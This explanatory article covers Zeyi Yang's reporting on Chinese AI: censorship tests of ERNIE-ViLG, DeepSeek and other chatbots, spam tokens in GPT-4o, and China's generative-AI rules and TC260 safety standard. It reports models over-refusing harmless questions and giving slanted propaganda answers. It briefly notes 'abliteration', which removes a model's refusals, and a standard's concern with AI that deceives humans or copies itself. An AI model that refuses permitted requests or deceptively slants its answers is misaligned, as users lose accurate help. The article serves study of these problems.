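# Zeyi Yang's reporting on Chinese AI models, companies and regulation

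## Who Zeyi Yang is and what he covers

Zeyi Yang is a New York journalist who covers Chinese technology for the magazine WIRED. Before that, he wrote China Report, a weekly newsletter from MIT Technology Review. Besides AI, he has reported on computer chips, electric cars, social media, immigration and LGBTQ rights. His AI stories deal mostly with things that are hard to follow from outside China, such as which questions Chinese models refuse to answer and what regulators ask of the companies that build them.

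### From Rest of World to WIRED

Yang graduated from Peking University and earned a master's degree in journalism and international affairs at Columbia University. In June 2020 he became a reporting fellow at Rest of World, a site about technology outside the West, where he wrote about startups and entrepreneurs. He also freelanced for the South China Morning Post and Nikkei Asian Review. The technology news site Protocol hired him to cover China in January 2021, as Roush (2021) reported in *Protocol hires Yang to cover China technology*. Roush also reported that during those years Yang had arranged and interpreted interviews with people in Wuhan for reporters at other publications. Much of his later AI reporting also draws on his ability to work between Chinese and English, since China's AI rules and much of the public argument about them are in Chinese.

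By September 2022, Yang was at MIT Technology Review. The magazine's short biography, *Zeyi Yang*, lists his subjects as semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media. An April 2023 biography on the page for the NüVoices podcast episode *What the West Gets Wrong about TikTok with Zeyi Yang* (2023) says the magazine's Tuesday newsletter, China Report, aimed to connect the Chinese tech industry with English-speaking readers. That aim would call for ordinary business news too, but the title of the newsletter's sign-up page, MIT Technology Review's *When tech and control collide*, suggests a narrower focus on conflict between technology and the state. In the episode, Yang discussed how China first received ChatGPT, and which worries about TikTok were valid and which were oversimplifications by members of Congress and the Western press.

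WIRED then hired him as a senior writer covering China on its business desk, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. He moved around the turn of 2025. On 2 January, Roush (2025) announced in *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter* that Caiwei Chen would cover China technology for Yang's old magazine. By 27 January, ABC News was interviewing Yang as WIRED's senior writer on Chinese tech in *What DeepSeek means for the future of AI and its rivals* (2025). In August, he and his colleague Louise Matsakis launched a WIRED newsletter called Made in China, according to Hickey (2025) in *Louise Matsakis on Made In China*.

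The descriptions of his WIRED stories here come from interviews with him and from other people's accounts, not from the text of the stories.

### His main AI stories

Yang was writing about Chinese AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These are the main stories and projects from then on:

- **September 2022, MIT Technology Review.** Yang reports that ERNIE-ViLG, an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu, blocks political prompts. *China's most advanced AI image generator already blocks political content* (2022), an Ars Technica story that the site Creative Collaboration reposted, credits him with the report.
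- **October 2023, MIT Technology Review.** He goes through a draft Chinese standard for judging whether a generative AI service is safe.
- **April 2024, MIT Technology Review.** He interviews the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang about why the Chinese government has gone easy on AI companies.
- **May 2024, MIT Technology Review.** A news story on 17 May and a China Report on 22 May describe spam phrases in the Chinese vocabulary of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI.
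- **January 2025, WIRED.** He explains how the startup DeepSeek built a model to rival OpenAI's. UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, lists the story in a notice of 25 January, and interviews with ABC News and Slate followed.
- **August 2025 onward, WIRED.** He writes Made in China with Matsakis.

GPT-4o is the only American model on the list, but the story about it is about the Chinese internet and the text that a developer can collect there. The rest of the list follows a change in the industry, from a leading Chinese model in 2022 that was notable for what it would not draw to one in January 2025 that could compete with the best American models. Many observers had expected censorship to prevent Chinese models from competing, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), but DeepSeek and others went on to build models that compete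 on the world market.

### Models and the companies that make them

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are units such as a word or part of a word. It stores what it learns in training in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Image generators such as ERNIE-ViLG are related systems that produce a picture from a description the user types.

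Some companies keep their weights private and let people use the model only through an app or a paid connection, while others publish the weights. A model with published weights is called open-weight. Many people loosely call it open source, although the company may keep its training data and code private. Anyone with enough computing power can host and modify an open-weight model, as Scientific American explained when the Chinese startup Moonshot announced such a release in July 2026. They can even remove a model's refusals altogether, a process that *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* (2026), a CBS News glossary that ChinaTechNews reposted, defines as "abliteration".

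A reporter who tests a model through a company's app sees the combined output of the model and any filtering software the company has added, while one who runs an open-weight model on their own machine sees its output without the company's filter.

Three of the five developers that come up most often in this field, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, were large internet companies long before they built language models. Baidu runs a search engine and makes the Ernie models. Alibaba, an online retailer, makes the Qwen family. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao. China blocks ChatGPT, their main American rival, so none of the three has to compete with it at home.

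DeepSeek and Moonshot are younger and smaller. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and was little known abroad until it released a model in January 2025. Slate's *The DeepSeek Panic*, a podcast episode with Yang as its guest, introduces that model as cheaper to produce than its rivals, more energy-efficient and open source. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). ("Yang" alone always means the journalist here.) Fortune also reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5. When Moonshot unveiled the larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American.

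That same month, Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, said Chinese companies now overwhelmingly dominate open models, and named Z.ai alongside DeepSeek and Kimi. This makes the questions Yang was asking in 2022 more important. At that time, a refusal or slant in a Chinese model mostly affected users in China. Now companies elsewhere can build products on the model's weights, and those products can inherit the same refusal or slant.

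### The regulators and the order of the rules

Two bodies matter most for China's AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of AI services for the public. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows that the CAC alone issued the drafts of China's first two sets of rules on algorithms and AI, and that other ministries added their signatures to the final versions. TC260 is a standards committee that turns cybersecurity and AI rules into technical requirements. For example, the CAC's 2022 rules required companies to watermark AI-generated content, and a 2023 technical standard specified how. Such a standard is not a law, but a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to follow it. Because TC260 documents contain the technical details, engineers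 and lawyers may learn more from them than from the rules they implement.

China wrote its AI rules for one application at a time. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) notes that many observers call this approach "vertical", in contrast to the European Union's "horizontal" one. The first rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide which posts, news or goods an app shows to each user. They gave users the right to switch recommendations off and set up a registry in which companies must file basic information about any algorithm that can sway public opinion. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters, followed on 10 January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the general public, and experts thought them milder than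 the draft from earlier that year, as Teng (2023) reported in a Hong Kong Free Press explainer.

The series continued on 10 April 2026, when the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions. A University of Cologne blog describes the measures as the first dedicated regulation of their kind in the world.

Sheehan argues that mid-level officials, academics, companies and journalists did most of the shaping of China's AI rules, although President Xi Jinping and other leaders sometimes set priorities. In 2020 a Chinese magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms put couriers in danger. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming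 "deepfakes". Chinese AI rules are therefore often the result of bargaining, and a reader who assumes that every clause expresses the leadership's intentions will misread some of them.

Chinese policy has also changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides the years since 2017 into four periods: heavy investment with little regulation until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, a looser period of catching up until early 2025, and an unsettled time since then. Yang's ERNIE-ViLG story appeared in the last months of the crackdown. Nearly all of his other AI reporting for MIT Technology Review falls in the looser period, and his WIRED work falls in the unsettled one. An article he wrote in 2024 about lenient regulators may therefore not hold for later years.

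### Observations, documents and opinions

A news story about AI usually mixes several kinds of evidence that need different checks. One kind is observation, where somebody typed a prompt into a model and recorded the answer. Other people can repeat the test, at least until the company changes the model. The usual doubts are whether the tester tried enough prompts and whether the answer came from the model itself or the app's filter.

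A reporter's reading of a document is easier to check, because anyone who knows Chinese or has a good translation can see whether, for example, a draft standard contains the requirement the reporter found in it. But the text shows only what a regulator has asked for. Other evidence is needed to establish whether companies comply and whether anyone punishes them if they don't.

A reporter's quotation from an expert is good evidence that the expert holds the view. Whether the view is correct depends on the expert's reasons, and the reporter may not share it.

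Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) excerpts at length Yang's newsletter of 22 May 2024 on GPT-4o. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography* credits the newsletter's central observation to Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University. Yang also quotes Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had joked that this is what happens when a developer avoids training on Chinese state media. Yang takes the remark as half serious, but a few lines later he points to official phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which suggest that a significant part of the data did come from state media. He waits until near the end to give an opinion of his own, which is that people outside China who use AI in Chinese deserve a product that works properly. Language Log's writer disagreed with him on that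 point.

The interview with Zhang needs the same care, because the argument that China has been lenient toward its AI companies is Zhang's own. Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, made it in an academic paper the same month and warned that leniency could let regulation lag until AI causes accidents or even disasters. Criticism of the argument therefore applies to the paper, while Yang is responsible for choosing to interview Zhang, for the questions he asked, and for whether readers also heard from anyone who disagreed.

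## What tests of the models showed

### Blocked words in ERNIE-ViLG

Baidu put a demo of its image generator ERNIE-ViLG online in late August 2022, and users soon noticed that it rejected certain prompts as "sensitive". MIT Technology Review tested a number of Chinese words in the demo for Yang's story *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI*. The demo blocked the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li. It also blocked "revolution" and "climb walls", slang for getting past China's internet controls, and would not draw Tiananmen Square.

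The demo accepted "democracy" and "government" alone but rejected "democracy Middle East" and "British government". This suggests that the filter banned certain combinations of words as well as single words, although a tester would have to try "British" and "Middle East" alone to be sure. Researchers had already shown in 2016 that combinations of keywords could trigger censorship on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, as Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recount in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. A rule against a combination of words applies regardless of what the user means, which would explain why the demo rejected a phrase as harmless to Beijing as "British government".

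The blocks probably came from filtering software outside the model. The demo on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, at first displayed an error message saying it had found sensitive words. By 12 September, the demo had switched to a vaguer message about "relevant rules". The test therefore did not show what the model itself had learned, only what Baidu's service would not draw.

The test also couldn't show which blocks the law required and which Baidu chose. Baidu declined to comment and had published no moderation policy. The block on Li's name suggests Baidu chose at least part of the list itself. 80 Level's *New Chinese Text-to-Image AI Model ERNIE-ViLG Censors Political Content* repeats the finding about combinations but credits it to MIT Technology Review, so it is not a second test.

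### Spam among GPT-4o's Chinese tokens

OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's vocabulary, the full list of tokens the model can read and write. Anyone who knows Chinese can look through it, so nobody had to prompt the model for the May 2024 story about GPT-4o.

The program that cuts text into tokens is the tokenizer. Developers build its vocabulary before they train the model, usually by a method known as byte-pair encoding:

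1. Take a large sample of text and break it into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A Chinese character takes up three.
2. Count every pair of neighbors and merge the most frequent pair into a new token.
3. Count again with the new token included, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

The method picks tokens automatically. A ten-character phrase becomes a token only if the phrase and every shorter piece merged to form it appear a great many times in the sample. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the merging can continue across a whole phrase.

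Princeton student Tianle Cai looked at GPT-4o's 100 longest Chinese tokens. Only three were common in everyday conversation, according to an extract from Yang's story *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*. Yang's later newsletter says more than 90 came from spam websites. The longest token means "free Japanese porn video to watch", and others advertise lotteries and betting.

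Cai's explanation was that OpenAI had not cleaned its Chinese data properly. Any large collection of web text contains spam, but developers normally remove most of it. The English tokens looked fine, as Cai pointed out in the copy of the story at Fanatical Futurist (2024). *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that the older GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not have this problem in Chinese. Yang's story suggests that so much spam got in because spammers hijack unrelated websites and fill them with advertisements. Even a developer who collects text only from respectable sites could therefore pick up a lot of spam.

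Dominik Lukes, a reader who commented at Language Log, complained that Yang's article went on to treat 90% as the share of spam in the training data. The blog's own writer made the same mistake. Spammers repeat the same long phrases, as another reader noted there, while ordinary writers vary theirs, so spam would be concentrated among the longest tokens even if it made up a small part of the text.

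A conference paper from 2025 gives better numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had a panel of six experts label every GPT-4o token of more than two Chinese characters. They counted pornography and gambling as pollution, along with unofficial games, video sites and phrases that make little sense. They then trained a language model on the panel's labels and used it, together with Google search results, to check other vocabularies. In all they covered nine vocabularies, which 23 models use. These are some of the results:

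| Vocabulary | Polluted long Chinese tokens | Share of all long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 6 | 5.77% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen 2 to 3 (Alibaba) | 48 | 1.00% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |

Pornography and gambling alone account for 678 of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens, or about 41%. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives "more than 23%", which does not match the paper's own table, while another 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues gives "more than 40%". All these figures are well below Cai's 90%, as one would expect if spam phrases tend to be long. Chinese developers drew on the same internet but ended up with far cleaner vocabularies, which supports Cai's explanation and means the spam was avoidable.

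The paper also estimates how much polluted text the tokens came from. Byte-pair encoding creates frequent tokens first, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates how common it was. The estimated frequency of the token at position *i* is e^*a* × *i*^*b*, where *a* and *b* come from text collections in which the researchers could count every token. They tested the formula on mC4, a public collection of web pages, and estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.14%. On a page from one Chinese news site in that collection, a single gambling term appeared 67 times above and below ordinary news, which fits Yang's account of hijacked websites.

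The researchers estimated that web pages related to one Japanese porn actress, whose name is a token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, make up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. They made no estimate for GPT-4o on any other subject. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new vocabulary from it, the name landed at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. OpenAI has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

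The paper also says that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". This is probably a mistake, because the two tokens are close together in the vocabulary and so should be about equally frequent by the paper's own method. The formula for a token's share of the text also multiplies by the token's length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

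It is less certain that GPT-4o was trained on all this spam. Lukes pointed out that a developer can build the tokenizer from one set of text and train the model on another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, which it often couldn't even repeat. The researchers think the model was trained on these phrases in the early stages but not the later ones. But the same failures would occur if OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw text and then cleaned the text before training the model, so that those tokens hardly ever appeared in the training data. The evidence for careless work on the tokenizer is therefore stronger than the evidence about the model's training data. OpenAI was still using the same vocabulary in GPT-5 in August 2025.

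### Filters and training in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so it matters whether a refusal comes from the model or from the company's filter. Yang's WIRED story *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* covers this question. Researchers at several universities have since studied both the model and the filter.

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested the filters on DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots with 80 politically sensitive questions. They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each of the 240 versions five times. They also recorded the data passing between the browser and the company's server, which let them see whether the service had blocked the question, the web search or the answer.

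Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao only 14. All five companies are legally required to control content, but these differences suggest that they have considerable freedom in how they do it.

If the filter in DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen or Doubao blocked a user's question once, it blocked that question in all five runs. Each of these questions contained a keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself, much as in ERNIE-ViLG three years earlier. Blocks on the answer were far less predictable, and only 29 of 349 blocked questions met one every time, because a model words its answer differently on each run and the new wording does not always trigger the filter. In one case Qwen answered a question about who leads China by naming Xi Jinping, and a filter outside the model then replaced the answer with a content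 warning.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that censorship appeared to be absent when DeepSeek's R1 ran on a local machine. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *R1dacted*. They identified sensitive topics from an archive of articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on those topics from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o. They kept only the questions that R1 censored and three other models did not flag as unsafe, which left about 10,030 English prompts.

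R1 gave a stock answer favorable to China to 97.3% of these prompts and refused the other 2.7%. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning that it normally produces before an answer. A bias that remains when the company's filter is absent must come from training. These percentages cover only prompts that R1 had already censored, so they don't measure how often it censors sensitive questions in general.

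Naseh and colleagues checked their prompts against other models. Without that comparison, a tester could easily mistake an ordinary safety refusal for Chinese censorship. An older set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political topics also drew refusals from R1, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them too. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that most models would refuse, whatever country they came from.

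In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) come closer to measuring how often R1 suppresses information. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed, plus 20 harmless ones for comparison. They used DeepSeek's paid API for programmers instead of the app. R1 returned an error or an empty reply for only 12 topics (1.9%). In another 72 cases (11.1%), its reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with the harmless topics.

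The 11.1% figure is only a rough measure because it depends on matching words. An answer that discussed the topic in other terms would count as censored, while one that named the topic and then praised the government would not. The study also can't fully separate the model's behavior from the filter's. Four of the 12 failures were error messages about risky content, which shows that DeepSeek also filters the API.

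Bias from training can also spread from one model to another. *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports new research finding that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit some of its silence on sensitive subjects. An American company's product could therefore have some of the same gaps even if it never runs the Chinese model.

### What a few prompts can show

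In January 2025, a researcher writing for the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech got DeepSeek R1 to contradict the Chinese government on several subjects. Its answers included statements that Xi's leadership was dictatorial, that the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang was a human rights violation, and that an invasion of Taiwan might fail. The researcher concluded that DeepSeek was not simply a propaganda tool. But a few days later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that DeepSeek had answered a question about the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha with Chinese government talking points.

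Both reports can be accurate. The first test was one conversation in Korean, about ten questions long, with a researcher trying to draw out forbidden answers. The first two replies were much closer to the official line, and one included the claim that democratization was impossible in China. The criticism came later, after the conversation had moved on to China's problems.

A single answer can prove that a behavior occurs, but not how common it is. The Korean conversation shows that R1 can criticize Xi, and NewsGuard's result shows that it can repeat official positions. Even five tries show little about frequency, because a model that refuses a request 45% of the time will still comply five times in a row about one time in twenty. Ablove and colleagues, for example, recorded blocked answers, but someone who asked once could easily have seen no censorship.

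A few prompts are even weaker evidence about causes, because a refusal can look the same to the user whether it comes from a keyword filter, political training or an ordinary safety rule. To tell these apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time, for example by running the same model with and without the company's software or putting the same question to other models. Yang's ERNIE-ViLG story did some of this by trying words alone and then together.

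### Newer models, Chinese and American

Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that refusals are now a weaker sign of a Chinese model's politics than they once were. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested current models with hundreds of questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and were more likely to answer and endorse the government's position. Exceptions included GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

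The results also depended on the language and format of Ozerov's questions. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, though the gap was much larger for Chinese models. Forcing a yes or no answer sometimes changed the results substantially and led more models to reason about what the tester expected. Ozerov scored answers against a Western liberal-democratic view, so the scores measure distance from that view rather than accuracy.

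The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave a balanced answer in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

American models have a related problem, consistent with the official phrases Zeyi Yang noticed in GPT-4o's vocabulary in 2024. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Eddie Yang (a political scientist) and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. If the language made no difference, the Chinese answer should have been more favorable to China's leaders and institutions about half the time. It was more favorable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude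 Opus, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*.

The same researchers also tested the cause directly by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 news items that the Chinese state had scripted. Llama 2's original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. The new version gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. This is strong evidence that state media in the training data can shift a model's answers. It does not prove that Beijing set out to influence American companies, or that state media explains the whole gap between languages in GPT-4o, whose training data remains secret. The team ran its tests in 2023 and 2024, so the models in the study are now old. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the older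 ones.

American models' refusals can also vary with the country a request is about. Osmonbekov describes how the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticize governments in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% in freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. That split is unlikely to be chance, but Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, it nearly always cited criminal law or laws against insulting the monarch in its reasoning, even though the testers were in Australia.

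## What the regulatory documents say about safety

China's rules are better evidence than chatbot tests of which refusals the law requires, because tests can't distinguish those refusals from others. Yang was covering the country's first rules for generative AI by spring 2023, when they were still a draft.

### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023. In *China isn't waiting to set down rules on generative AI*, Yang (2023) described it as a mix of sensible limits on AI risks and the Chinese government's usual heavy intervention in the technology industry. The sensible part included clauses that critics of AI in the West also wanted. Developers would have to respect privacy and intellectual property in their training data, avoid discrimination, and be open about where the data came from. But users would have to register under their real names,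 and AI content would have to "reflect the core values of socialism."

The draft's rules on training data were mostly new. An expert in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* pointed out that China's earlier rules on deep synthesis had barely touched the subject. Huang and Curl write in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations* that the draft also required models to be "accurate and true". No chatbot at the time could have met that requirement consistently.

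Yang paid particular attention to the penalties. The maximum fine was 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to build a large language model. He acknowledged that repeated fines could add up, but took the low figure as a sign that the government wanted companies to keep working on AI.

The final rules support his reading. Seven agencies, including those for economic planning, science and industry, issued the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. One major change limited the rules to services offered to the public, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. The rules therefore exempt research and chatbots that a company builds only for its own staff. Another change was to ask companies to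 take "effective measures" to improve accuracy. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* cites that phrase as an example of how abstract the rules are. The requirement to follow socialist values stayed, as Teng reported.

Yang had expected regulators to need a few more months to finish the rules, and the rules to take effect months after that. They took effect on 15 August, eleven weeks after his newsletter.

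### The TC260 draft as a procedure

A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to register it and submit documents showing how it complies. ChinaTalk calls this registration the most important enforcement tool of the Interim Measures. But companies had to guess which "effective measures" would satisfy the CAC until 11 October 2023, when the standards committee TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*.

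Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed the draft out to Yang, who wrote a story about it. AIPressRoom's *China's plan to judge the safety of generative AI*, a partial repost of the story, quotes Sheehan saying the draft gives companies "a rubric or a playbook" for complying with vague rules. Best of AI's *China has a new plan for judging the safety of generative AI*, a summary of the story, notes that a TC260 standard carries no penalties of its own. A company must still assess its service against every item and submit the results when it applies to register.

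The company first checks each source of training data, and if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information", it must blacklist the source. Older rules for online platforms define 20 types of such information. The company also can't use material that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, or collect data from websites whose owners forbid it. It then checks the collection as a whole by reading at least 4,000 random items by hand and scanning at least 10% of the data with software.

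AIPressRoom's copy of Yang's story combines two separate checks in the draft. It describes companies sampling 4,000 items from one source and banning the source if over 5% are bad. In the English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the 4,000 items come from the whole collection, and the draft sets no sample size for a single source. Sampling 4,000 items from every source would be far more work for a company with hundreds of sources.

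Next, the company prepares a keyword list and three sets of test questions:

- **Keywords.** At least 10,000, generally no longer than ten Chinese characters each.
- **Questions for judging answers.** At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks in the draft's appendix.
- **Questions the model should refuse.** At least 500.
- **Questions the model should answer.** At least 500. They must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

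The company chooses the keywords and writes the questions. The draft sets minimum numbers of keywords for 17 of the risks, but these add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500. That freedom may be one reason Ablove and colleagues found such large differences in what Chinese chatbots block.

Suppose a company is preparing to register a chatbot called Lantern. It has already dropped one web forum from the training data because 6.2% of the posts were illegal or unhealthy. It then runs the remaining tests with the smallest samples the draft allows. "Clean" here means free of all 31 risks.

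| Test | Pass mark | Lantern's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training items, checked by hand | At least 96% | 3,868 of 4,000 (96.7%) | Pass |
| Clean training items, checked by software | At least 98% | 98.4% | Pass |
| Clean answers, checked by hand | At least 90% | 931 of 1,000 (93.1%) | Pass |
| Clean answers, checked by keyword | At least 90% | 952 of 1,000 (95.2%) | Pass |
| Clean answers, checked by a classification model | At least 90% | 917 of 1,000 (91.7%) | Pass |
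| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95% | 288 of 300 (96%) | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% | 24 of 300 (8%) | Fail |

Lantern fails because it refuses too many harmless questions. To pass, it must answer nine more of them, but it can answer only three more of the forbidden ones. A cruder keyword filter would make the problem worse. The company must explain any failed item in its report, though the draft doesn't specify whether the regulator would then reject the application.

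Chance also affects the result when samples are this small. A model that refuses 6% of all harmless questions should fail, but it would pass on roughly one in four random samples of 300.

The 90% mark for clean answers applies to the model's raw output, so an external filter that replaces bad answers doesn't help a company meet it. The draft tells companies to make safety a main measure of quality during training, and to fix later problems by training the model further. Rules like these would produce the kind of trained-in bias that Naseh and colleagues found in DeepSeek's R1, but this doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained R1 that way because of the rules.

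According to Best of AI's summary, Yang's story also reports that models should not make their censorship too obvious. The draft contains no such sentence, but the claim is a reasonable interpretation of the 5% limit on refusals, because a model that has to answer questions about China's political system can't avoid the subject by refusing every time. In Ozerov's 2026 tests, most recent Chinese models rarely refused and were more likely to endorse the government's position, which is how a model that met both limits might behave.

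### What *anquan* covers

The draft's Chinese title uses *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. TC260's English title uses "security", but the CSET translators mostly chose "safety" because the draft is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. The first group of risks in the appendix includes political speech, which an English reader might not expect either word to cover.

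| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | None | 20 |
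| Failures in sensitive uses | 2 | False or useless answers in medicine | None | 20 |

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming the state's security or image, and encouraging separatism. Developers in many countries filter out most of the others, such as terrorism and pornography.

The minimums are a rough guide to priorities. The draft requires fewer test questions for privacy than for subversion, and no privacy keywords, though it separately requires companies to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information in training. None of the 31 risks is about people losing control of an AI system.

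### The final text and the national standard

The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, came out on 29 February 2024 with every pass mark unchanged. But the minimum sizes of the keyword list and two of the three question banks became recommendations, and missing them doesn't affect the overall result, so Lantern's developer could apparently pass with 6,000 keywords. The bank of questions the model should refuse kept its compulsory minimum of 500.

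Some other requirements also became weaker. The draft banned errors in generated content, while the final text calls for technical measures to reduce them. A similar change occurred between the April 2023 rules and the Interim Measures. The final text also dropped a requirement for written consent before training on faces and other biometric data.

Other requirements became stricter. Companies must take measures such as suspending users who enter illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. They must also assess whether their supply of chips is secure.

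TC260 also added a passage on severe risks, asking providers to pay close attention to AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It included no test questions or pass marks for this passage, so a company has almost no way to fail it.

The final text of these requirements lists Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among its drafters, and DeepSeek helped draft the next version.

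That version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same pass marks, so Lantern would get the same results, but the refusal rates and question bank sizes are now in an appendix marked "for reference".

The national standard adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The question banks should now cover every language a service supports. This could matter a lot because several studies have found that a model's political answers change with the language of the question. The main text no longer includes the passage on severe risks, the check on chip supply, or the rule that companies build only on models registered with the regulator.

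It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these documents. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in an industry where competition is fierce and new models come out so often.

### Four developments to watch in 2024

In a 2024 article for MIT Technology Review, Yang told readers to watch four developments. *Navigating the AI Maze*, van Rijmenam's summary of the article, lists them as a comprehensive AI law, a "negative list", third-party evaluation of models, and lenient treatment of copyright.

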